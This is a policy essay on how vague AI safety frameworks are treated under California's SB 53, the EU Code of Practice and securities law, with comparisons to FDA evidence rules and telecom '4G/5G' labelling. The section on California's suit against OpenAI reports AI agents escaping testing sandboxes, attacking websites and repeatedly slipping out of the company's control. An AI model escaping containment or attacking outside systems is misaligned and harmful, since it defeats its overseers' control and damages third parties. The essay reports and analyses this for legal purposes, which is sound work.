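In both 2026 disputes over its thresholds, OpenAI interpreted its own framework and decided whether it had complied. A court could overrule it only if some law gave the wording legal effect. Several laws may do so, and loose wording protects a company much better under some than others.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors, and handling the risks of internal use. The act sets no capability threshold and no limit on acceptable risk. A developer that accurately described a weak approach and followed it would meet these requirements.

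The act also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about complying with their own frameworks. It does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A developer commits a violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish one, makes a misleading statement or fails to report a serious incident.

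The good-faith provision protects a company's statements but not its conduct. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards before any "large-scale internal deployment", gives a model to 2,000 engineers without them, and announces that it has followed its framework because it doesn't consider 2,000 users "large-scale". If a judge disagrees, the company may still be able to defend the announcement as an honest and reasonable reading, but it could not use that defence against the charge that it broke the framework.

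A judge would first have to interpret the wording, and SB 53 is too new for courts to have settled how to do that. In contract cases, judges often read an unclear term against whoever drafted it. In penalty cases, they are more inclined to read it in the defendant's favor, because people should be able to tell in advance what the law will punish.

Because the state enforces what a company wrote, specific promises carry more legal risk than general ones. In 2024 Anthropic missed its three-month deadline for a round of tests by three days. The same delay today, under a framework published for SB 53, would break the law, but almost certainly not if the company had only promised to test "at appropriate intervals".

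The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and European law, contains both firm and loose promises. OpenAI commits to reassessing the framework at least every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days, the same deadlines SB 53 sets. It also says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and may run lighter tests "from time to time". This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to doing either, though a company might choose it because it doesn't yet know what it will need.

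The fine is a weak reason to write vaguely. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion, or $1 million in less than half an hour. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably cost it more than the fine, through lost customers and further lawsuits. That cost falls mainly on companies whose promises were specific enough to break.

A developer must review its framework every year but can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change. A company that expects to miss a three-month deadline in its framework can therefore extend it to six months before missing it, as long as it explains why.

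### Measurable tiers in Europe

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies less freedom to write vague thresholds. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, make the tiers measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must do this for each of four named risks: weapons (including biological and chemical weapons), hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

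OpenAI's framework shows why the Code requires a tier that has not yet been reached. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for hacking, and the third repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI has declared that Astra meets the Critical threshold, so the published scale has no tier above Astra's. To satisfy the Code, OpenAI would need a fourth tier, unless the fuller framework it prepares for the European Commission already has one.

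The word "measurable" also leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI describes its hacking tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the third depends on "many" hardened systems, and "many" was one of the words disputed after the Hugging Face incident. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, its impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human". The published document has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which may be good policy but is not what the Code requires.

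The Commission has more power than California's Attorney General to challenge the tiers themselves. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. The Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act, not just of the Code. Signatories send the Commission their full frameworks but only have to publish summaries, so a company could write precise tiers that the public never sees.

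### Two documents for one set of risks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers hacking, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it has its own capability tiers. The Responsible Scaling Policy continued as a voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, publishing the Frontier Governance Framework and keeping the Preparedness Framework.

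Both companies give the same basic reason, which is that their own practices differ from legal minimums. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" regulation. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law because the framework is partly meant to advance the science of managing severe risks.

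OpenAI's two documents differ in ways that matter if something goes wrong:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Models covered | Does not depend on training computation | Those that meet the legal definitions, mainly after external release |
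| Highest hacking level | Critical | Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
| Duty at that level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Status | Voluntary | OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 |

An attack that could kill 500 people counts as severe harm in the legal document but not in the voluntary one. The legal figures come from SB 53, although the act counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The biological capability thresholds are the same in both documents, and the hacking thresholds are nearly the same. One would expect the legal document's thresholds to be lower, since a model may be able to help kill 100 people well before it can help kill thousands. OpenAI seems to have reused tiers that were designed for a different definition of harm.

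The split could lead companies to keep their strongest promises where the state cannot enforce them. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is only in its voluntary framework. The disputed sentence about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex is also only there, so a critic making the same complaint today would find it harder to use SB 53. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the act would stop companies from quietly abandoning established transparency practices. Two months later, it openly removed the pause commitment from its voluntary policy and gave its reasons, though the act did not require it to explain a change to a voluntary document.

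A reasonable defence of the split is that if every internal rule were enforceable, lawyers would probably remove the most ambitious ones, and the public would learn less about what a company was trying to do. For example, Anthropic's rough figures for the number of world-leading weapons specialists are useful to readers, but a cautious lawyer would not put them in a document that the company could be penalised for breaching.

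The split also leaves some legal risk in the voluntary document. OpenAI states that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the legal one refers readers to an appendix of the other for details of how the company makes deployment decisions. The Attorney General could argue that this makes the appendix part of the enforceable framework. A company that breaks a voluntary promise but announces that it kept it has also made a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and SB 53 bans such statements if they are materially misleading, whichever document they describe.

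### Boasts, opinions and forecasts

Outside safety frameworks, a company faces the ordinary law on misleading customers and investors. In American law, a company cannot be sued over puffery, which is a claim so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it as a fact. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar*, a 2003 case about satellite television, a California appeals court treated the promise of "crystal clear" pictures as puffery, but not the promise of 50 channels, because customers could count them.

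Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" would almost certainly be puffery, because it did not attribute any particular ability to Astra and Brockman called AGI a "spiritual concept". OpenAI's report that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons is much closer to the 50 channels. If the figure were wrong, or came from an unrepresentative selection of tests, a customer could prove it. Publishing a test result is therefore legally riskier for a company than announcing an AGI era.

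Context can affect whether investors reasonably take a loosely worded claim as a statement of fact. Until April 2026, an official declaration of AGI could have triggered changes to Microsoft's rights, so investors would have had good reason to take it as one, however loosely the companies had defined the term.

A more careful company might say that it believes it has reached AGI. The leading case on such statements is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors in the registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The government later sued over the contracts. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong.

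The company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if the sentence contained a false statement of fact. "We believe this is AGI because it beat doctors in every hospital trial" would be grounds for a lawsuit if there had been no trials. It can also be liable for leaving out facts about the basis of its opinion if the omission would mislead a reasonable investor. Suppose a company tells investors it believes its system is AGI, but its own evaluation team has concluded that the system fails at most office jobs. The company could argue that both views were reasonable because "AGI" is vague, but that argument would be much weaker if it had defined AGI by office work a few pages earlier.

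A 1995 federal law gives forecasts separate protection. Investors generally cannot sue a listed company over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. So a listed company that predicts AGI within a year, and lists the reasons it might not happen, is fairly safe. This protection does not cover initial public offerings, although courts may still take clear warnings into account.

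That exception matters for Anthropic, which amended its registration statement on 10 November 2026, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). According to the complaint, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. If a company used AGI in a prospectus as a reason to invest but did not define it, a court would have to work out what a reasonable investor would have understood. A definition would give disappointed investors something specific to test, but it would also make it harder for them to argue that they had relied on a more generous meaning. A lawyer might therefore reasonably recommend either defining the term or leaving it undefined.

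Courts have been cautious about treating corporate principles as promises to investors. Hewlett-Packard was sued after its chief executive broke the company's code of ethics, and in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the suit, partly because the code was "inherently aspirational". A company could make the same argument about a voluntary safety framework. The argument is strong for a general commitment to safety but weak for a sentence such as "we monitor all training runs", which was either true or false when the company wrote it.

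### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites public nuisance law, which lets the state act against conditions that endanger a community or a large number of people.

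The state's deception claim is about how OpenAI described its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, that its sandboxes were strong enough to hold them, and that it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls these statements misleading because, it alleges, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

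OpenAI could argue that "robust" is puffery, like "crystal clear". It would have more difficulty making that argument about "constant", because the state can check which experiments OpenAI monitored. OpenAI disclosed in August that its monitoring had not covered every use of models with tools. A statement about a sandbox's strength falls between the two, because an escape proves that the sandbox was not strong enough on that occasion, but not that OpenAI had misled anyone about it beforehand.

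The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, these included the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework. If a court accepts this, OpenAI's voluntary promise will have had legal consequences.

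SB 53 is not among the laws in the caption. The state could still use it through the Unfair Competition Law, under which a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice. But SB 53 does not fit the incident well, because it is about catastrophic risks and most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death or injury. The models were also in testing, and the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only in some cases.

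The state might still have had an argument under SB 53. OpenAI published that framework less than two months before the attack, and wrote in its security chapter that "environments are continuously monitored" and that model execution is sandboxed, "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing network traffic. These are among the firmest statements in the document. OpenAI could reply that the chapter is about protecting models from theft, and the sandboxing statement appears under the heading of insider threats. But a reader could easily interpret the statements more broadly.

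The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI promised. The state argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. Its complaint notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports the claim that the company knew of the danger. Warnings that would protect a company in a suit by investors can therefore help the state show that the company knew of a danger. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs' June 2026 suit over ChatGPT also combines claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance, but its allegations are about harm to users.

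Headwaters Wire reports that California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants. It also wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and abatement of the nuisance. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each of 10,000 people who received a misleading assurance, they would owe $50 million. California courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

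The state says it doesn't know the full number of incidents. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The objection to being singled out may be fair, but it does not address whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

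Days earlier, four nonprofits had brought their own suit under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, quote executives' warnings at length and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent continuing harm. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is future catastrophe.

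If California wins an injunction, the order will have to be clear enough for OpenAI to know what it must do. An order to monitor models "adequately" would be as vague as OpenAI's own documents. The judge, or the two sides in a settlement, would have to specify which experiments need monitoring, how quickly someone must respond to an alert, and what to do when an agent escapes.

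## Pharmaceuticals: the fight over what proves a drug works

The word "adequate" has caused disputes in drug law too. In 1962 the US Congress required manufacturers to show that their drugs worked, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Manufacturers and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines for sale, then argued for years about what those words required. The FDA won, and companies could no longer interpret the phrase for themselves.

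### From a phrase to a definition

Before 1962, a manufacturer only had to show that a new drug was safe. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to require proof of effectiveness reached the Senate that July without a definition of "substantial evidence". President Kennedy objected that this was inadequate, and the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative had caused severe birth defects, added to the pressure. The Senate committee then wrote in a requirement for adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts.

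The industry had supported the principle. Eugene Beesley, president of Eli Lilly and chairman of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, told senators that companies should have to submit substantial evidence before introducing a new drug. The fight began when the FDA applied the same requirement to drugs already on sale.

The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the roughly 4,000 drugs approved since 1938 that were still on the market. The Academy's panels of specialists examined about 16,500 claims that manufacturers had made. They found no substantial evidence for 70% of the claims, and judged only 434 drugs effective for every claimed use. Yet they called only about 7% of the drugs ineffective outright. Most received ratings in between, such as "probably effective" or "possibly effective". The companies selling these drugs therefore had a large stake in how much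 evidence counted as "substantial".

Upjohn's Panalba, a combination of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin on sale since 1957, became the test case. Thirty specialists unanimously judged it ineffective as a combination, and novobiocin could cause rashes and liver problems. When the FDA moved to take Panalba off the market in 1969, its commissioner, Herbert Ley, told Congress that the struggle over such drugs was a "conflict between commercial and therapeutic goals", as Mintz (1969) reported in *Science*.

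Upjohn answered that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed its Panalba products and that patients had received more than 750 million doses. It also submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials. The FDA identified three partly controlled studies among the evidence, all with serious gaps. In *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sided with the FDA and held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not enough on their own to show that a drug works. A doctor who gives Panalba to 100 patients and sees 90 recover doesn't know how many would have recovered on tetracycline alone, and giving Panalba to more patients wouldn't answer that without a comparison group.

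The FDA had published rules on what counted as an adequate study on the same day as its final order against Panalba. In January 1970 a federal court in Delaware struck them down because the agency had not given the public notice or a chance to comment. The FDA invited comments and reissued the rules in May. A study now had to:

- state its objective clearly
- select suitable patients and assign them to groups in a way that limits bias
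- explain how researchers observed the results and limited bias in doing so
- compare the treatment with a control, using one of four recognised methods
- summarise how researchers analysed the data.

Testimonials and isolated case reports were no longer enough to support a claim that a drug worked, although the FDA could waive a requirement that did not suit a particular study.

The manufacturers' association sued again. It argued that Congress had chosen the word "substantial" so that a drug could stay on sale if a substantial number of experts believed it worked, even if most did not. The Senate committee had given this argument some support by writing that a difference of responsible opinion should not disqualify a drug. But the committee had also specified the kind of study that the experts in the minority had to rely on. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, in *Pharmaceutical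 Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), upheld the new rules and called the criteria minimal requirements for any valid study.

The association had told the FDA that there was "very little dispute" about the value of such principles for current and future research. It wanted the FDA to issue them as guidelines and accept weaker evidence for older drugs. The industry knew how to make the phrase more precise, so honest uncertainty explains little of its resistance. Its complaint about timing was fairer, because companies had tested their older products under different rules and there were too few researchers to retest everything quickly. But guidelines would have left each manufacturer much more room to decide whether its own evidence was good enough.

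The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). Hynson sold Lutrexin, a drug used for premature labour and period pain, among other things. The Court held that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a manufacturer with no study that appeared, on its face, to meet the rules. A drug that experts "generally recognized" as safe and effective might not need approval, and Hynson wanted to prove this recognition with doctors' testimony and existing literature. The Court ruled that the experts' agreement also had to rest on adequate studies. Hynson still got a hearing, because a majority of the justices thought its evidence was sufficient for one. The FDA had the power to define the phrase, but courts could still review how it applied its definition.

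The rules left many terms vague, such as "suitable" patients, but they changed the kind of evidence a company had to produce. A company without that evidence lost the right to sell the drug. By the mid-1980s the FDA had found roughly a thousand older products ineffective. It also applied the panels' findings to the many copies that manufacturers had marketed without applying for approval. Even so, Panalba stayed on sale for more than seven years after Congress passed the law.

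### Choosing the measure of success afterwards

An adequate study can still mislead if researchers choose its endpoint, the outcome by which they judge the drug, after seeing the results. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. If researchers measure 12 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975^12, or about 26%. Real outcomes are usually correlated, which lowers the figure, but a company can still greatly increase its chance of a favorable result without falsifying anything.

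Since 2000, researchers have been able to declare in advance which outcomes they will measure on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

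Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have counted as successes.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which leaves a new drug less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Tougher comparisons don't explain the decline, because researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods.

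Their list of trials shows that a change in the type of main outcome does not account for the decline. About half of the earlier trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to change than the death rate, while only four of the later ones did. But among trials that measured events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, successes still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21. The funding dates are a bigger problem for the registration theory. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the register opened, so it probably did not influence how researchers originally chose those trials' main outcomes. It could still have discouraged them from switching outcomes at publication.

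The 8% is also lower than the rate in other very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review, found that 33 of 120 such trials, or 28%, favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably explains some of the fall from 57%, but the evidence does not show how much.

Registration also does little if nobody checks the published paper against the register. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and found discrepancies in 58. The trials' researchers had correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and had added 365 outcomes without disclosing the additions.

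All five journals endorsed reporting guidelines that let researchers change outcomes only if they disclose the change. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* published none, and neither did the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which replied that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report.

A discrepancy does not prove that anyone hid a failure, and Goldacre and colleagues did not try to judge motives. The *New England Journal* reported 27 of 28 planned main outcomes correctly. But a journal that publicly endorses a rule and then decides for itself when to follow it is in much the same position as an AI company with a voluntary safety framework. The register at least gave outsiders a dated record they could use to show what had changed.

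### Faster approval on weaker measures

Strict evidence rules can lead to deaths when a disease kills faster than researchers can finish a trial. In the early 1990s, AIDS activists pressed the FDA to accept surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. In 1991 the agency approved the HIV drug didanosine partly because it raised counts of the immune cells that HIV destroys. The following year the agency created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if a surrogate endpoint is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company may have to run a further trial to confirm that benefit.

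In 1996, the FDA approved indinavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs, in 42 days. Drug combinations that included this class helped cut US AIDS deaths by almost half between 1996 and 1997. Later trials confirmed that patients taking them lived longer, so the FDA was right not to wait for survival data.

Cancer patients have benefited too. The FDA approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Prasad and Makary (2026) point out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the effect on deaths is visible in national statistics, and that Swedish patients' life expectancy returned to normal.

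Other surrogates have misled doctors badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably expecting this to prevent sudden death. One trial on Kaplan and Irvin's list tested this, and more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. The list also includes a 1995 trial in which hormone treatment improved women's blood lipids or blood pressure, and a 2002 trial in which a combination of hormones increased heart disease.

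Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how a regulator can loosen a definition when it makes a decision. Biogen stopped two identical trials early in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. It then analysed further data and found that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial by 22%, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, while the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

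At that meeting, FDA officials said they were not using the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, as a surrogate for benefit. In June 2021 they granted aducanumab accelerated approval because it removed amyloid. The law allowed this, and the drug clearly did remove amyloid, but the agency had replaced a disputed result on patients' abilities with a favourable result on a surrogate after seeing both. Three advisers resigned after the approval.

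Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for aducanumab and had until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for the drug only in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon the drug and the unfinished trial, saying it wanted to spend the money elsewhere. The trial therefore never established whether the drug helped patients. A related drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial that reported in 2022, so amyloid may have been a better surrogate than the critics thought. But that doesn't justify the decision to approve aducanumab, since officials did not have this evidence in 2021.

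Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval more quickly if the trial fails or the company neglects it.

### One trial instead of two

The FDA traditionally wanted two successful trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. In September 2025 it announced a more flexible process for some very rare genetic diseases. In February 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, a senior official, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the default for new drugs. Supporting evidence might be knowledge of how a drug works in the body, or results from similar drugs.

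Prasad and Makary calculate that a useless substance would pass one trial 250 times in 10,000, and two trials about six times. A second trial also makes it harder to benefit from choosing an outcome after seeing the results. In the example with 12 outcomes, the chance that the same outcome looks good in both trials is below 1%.

But a second trial also rejects some good drugs. Suppose 300 of 1,000 drugs work, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that does. Requiring one trial would let through 270 working drugs and about 17 useless ones, while requiring two would let through 243 working drugs and probably no useless ones. The one-trial rule would therefore give patients 27 more working drugs and about 17 more useless ones, before subtracting any that the supporting evidence screens out. Each trial also costs $30 million to $150 million by Prasad and Makary's estimate, and can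 take years.

The FDA's new one-trial default is a smaller change than it sounds. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals had most often relied on a single study since 2017. The FDA can also still ask for more, for instance when a trial measures only a surrogate endpoint. In June it issued revised draft guidance that expanded the cases where one trial should be enough, but Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* notes that the underlying law has not changed. In September, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a rigid default.

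The way the FDA made the change may matter more than the number of trials. BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that the policy had already pushed out at least one senior official. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA leaders questioned how the agency had developed and announced it. In 1970 a court made the FDA start again because it had not consulted anyone about binding rules. In 2026 two officials announced a new default in a journal article, and the FDA formally requested comments on the guidance four months later. Both officials had left their posts by December. A definition can still change after it moves from companies to a regulator, but courts, rival agencies and the press then have someone to hold responsible.

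### How far the comparison reaches

The FDA's definition mattered because the agency could refuse to let a company sell a drug. AI developers don't need approval from any American agency before releasing a model. Nor do they need the European Commission's permission, though it can fine them and call for a model's withdrawal. An AI company with poor evidence can therefore release its model unless its own policy forbids it. A cannot-rule-out decision puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as drug law puts it on the manufacturer, but the developer decides what counts as enough proof.

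A regulator with more power would still need something stable to measure. Death and heart attacks mean the same thing in every drug trial, but AGI has no comparable outcome. Dangerous capabilities have clearer outcomes, such as a successful attack with a biological weapon, but researchers can't observe these in a trial. Every test for such a capability is therefore a surrogate that no trial can later confirm. Doctors learned that their heart rhythm drugs were killing people because someone eventually counted the deaths. If a test misses a dangerous biological capability, the first clear evidence of the mistake could be an attack.

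AI developers also often want to show that a model lacks some effect. A small study that finds no significant difference is weak evidence of this. Drug researchers handle a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, in which they set in advance the largest difference they would accept and then test whether the real one is smaller. An AI company could decide that its model must not raise novices' success at a laboratory task by more than two percentage points. If 5% succeed without AI, the company would need about 3,700 participants to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if the model gave no help. The AI biology trial had 153. Designing such a trial would still require the company to state how much help it considers significant.

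Long trials are probably the hardest part of drug regulation to copy for AI, because a company may replace its model several times before one finishes. The Panalba that the FDA banned was the same combination that Upjohn had launched in 1957, so a trial of it at any point in those years would have remained relevant. If an AI model gives novices dangerous help, its stronger successor probably will too unless the safeguards improve, so a regulator could reasonably carry that finding forward. A reassuring result applies only to the model tested. Registering AI evaluations in advance avoids this problem, because a developer can publish its chosen measure the day before it runs the test.

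## Telecom: the fights over 4G, 5G, broadband and fair licensing

In telecoms, the body that writes a definition often can't enforce it, whereas the FDA could both define "adequate" evidence and stop the sale of any drug that lacked it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, set the tests for fourth-generation mobile networks but had no control over American carriers' advertisements. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), does have legal powers. It decides how fast an internet connection must be to count as broadband, and that threshold helps determine whether the FCC itself has to act. The organisations that write mobile and Wi-Fi standards ask patent owners to promise "reasonable" terms, and mostly leave others to work out what that means.

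### What counted as 4G

In October 2010 the ITU (2010) finished assessing six proposals for IMT-Advanced, a standard it had been planning since 2002. The proposals had merged into two technologies, LTE-Advanced and WirelessMAN-Advanced, which the ITU called "true 4G". The standard's targets included 1 gigabit per second for a stationary user, and no carrier was selling anything close to that. Verizon was about to launch a network using an earlier version of LTE and expected downloads of up to 12 megabits per second (Mbps), according to eWeek's *LTE-Advanced is a 4G Technology, ITU Says*.

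American carriers were already using the term. Sprint had started marketing a "4G" phone that summer. In early November T-Mobile began advertising "America's Largest 4G Network", although the rest of the industry considered its technology 3G. T-Mobile argued that most customers thought 4G was about speed, and that its network was as fast as the new ones (Svensson, 2010, *T-Mobile renames upgraded 3G network '4G'*). Sprint replied that 4G referred to the underlying technology. But Sprint's and Verizon's networks also failed the ITU's test, so neither was well placed to have T-Mobile's advertisements stopped.

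On 1 December a standards committee of the IEEE, an engineering body whose technology some of these networks used, asked the ITU to clarify what it meant by "4G". IEEE 802's *ITU's use of the term "4G" with respect to IMT-Advanced* (2010) points out that companies and governments had called existing products 4G before the ITU narrowed the term, and that the ITU's own working party had recommended against using it at all. Five days later the ITU (2010) acknowledged that the term, "while undefined", might also apply to LTE, WiMax (the technology behind Sprint's phone) and improved 3G networks. The ITU gave no reason for the change, though the timing suggests that complaints like the IEEE's had some effect.

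AT&T also reversed its position. In September 2010 its executives called its network 3G. In November the company said that T-Mobile might be confusing customers about what 4G was, according to IntoMobile (2010). One of AT&T's own directors chaired the ITU working party that had set the strict test. In January 2011 AT&T relabelled its network 4G. Fox News' *AT&T Pins 4G Label to Existing Network* quotes the head of AT&T's wireless business as saying that "the whole industry has come to equate more speed with 4G".

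The carriers cannot blame this on a lack of technical knowledge, because they ignored a measurable definition. They could fairly complain that the ITU had claimed a term others were already using. That complaint excuses Sprint more than AT&T, which criticised a rival's label and then adopted it two months later for the same kind of technology.

By 2012 the looser meaning of "4G" had become accepted. BBB National Programs' *NAD Finds T-Mobile Took Necessary, Proper Action* (2012) describes AT&T's complaint against T-Mobile's claim "America's Largest 4G Network". AT&T disputed the word "largest", and T-Mobile's right to use "4G" was no longer at issue.

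Suppose a supplier's contract had promised a carrier a bonus for launching a national "4G" network. No carrier qualified under the ITU's definition in late October 2010. By January 2011, T-Mobile and AT&T could both have claimed the bonus for networks they already had. A contract that named IMT-Advanced instead of "4G" would have avoided the problem. Microsoft faced a similar risk while its rights depended on "AGI".

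"AGI" may also come to mean whatever the leading companies are selling, and Greg Brockman's "AGI era" was a step in that direction. But the ITU kept its strict test even after it loosened its use of the term "4G". Its *IMT-Advanced standards announced for next-generation mobile technology* (2012) records that ITU members agreed the detailed specifications in January 2012, and an engineer could still check a network against them. For AGI there are only competing proposals from companies and researchers, so anyone who wants a stricter contract has no agreed standard to cite.

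### AT&T's "5G E"

When AT&T relabelled its network in 2011, MediaPost's *AT&T Extends 4G Farce At CES* (2011) asked what would stop carriers from claiming 5G next, since nobody had written a standard for it. AT&T introduced the name "5G Evolution" in 2017 for an improved 4G network. Engineers had agreed a 5G standard by December 2018, but AT&T still began showing "5G E" in the corner of customers' phones that month. The label appeared on iPhones in February 2019, when no iPhone could connect to a 5G network. Techdirt's *AT&T Settles Lawsuit Over 'Fake 5G,' Won't Change A Thing* (2019) recounts that Marc Benioff, who ran the software company Salesforce, asked on Twitter whether he now had 5G in San Francisco.

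AT&T made the checkable claim that 5G Evolution was up to twice as fast as standard LTE. Opensignal's *Quantifying the real-world experience of 5G E* (2019) compared this claim with the speeds that customers of all the main carriers got on the same phone models. AT&T's customers got faster speeds on these phones than on older ones, but so did the other carriers' customers. WRAL TechWire gives average download speeds of 29.9 Mbps for Verizon, 29.4 for T-Mobile and 28.8 for AT&T.

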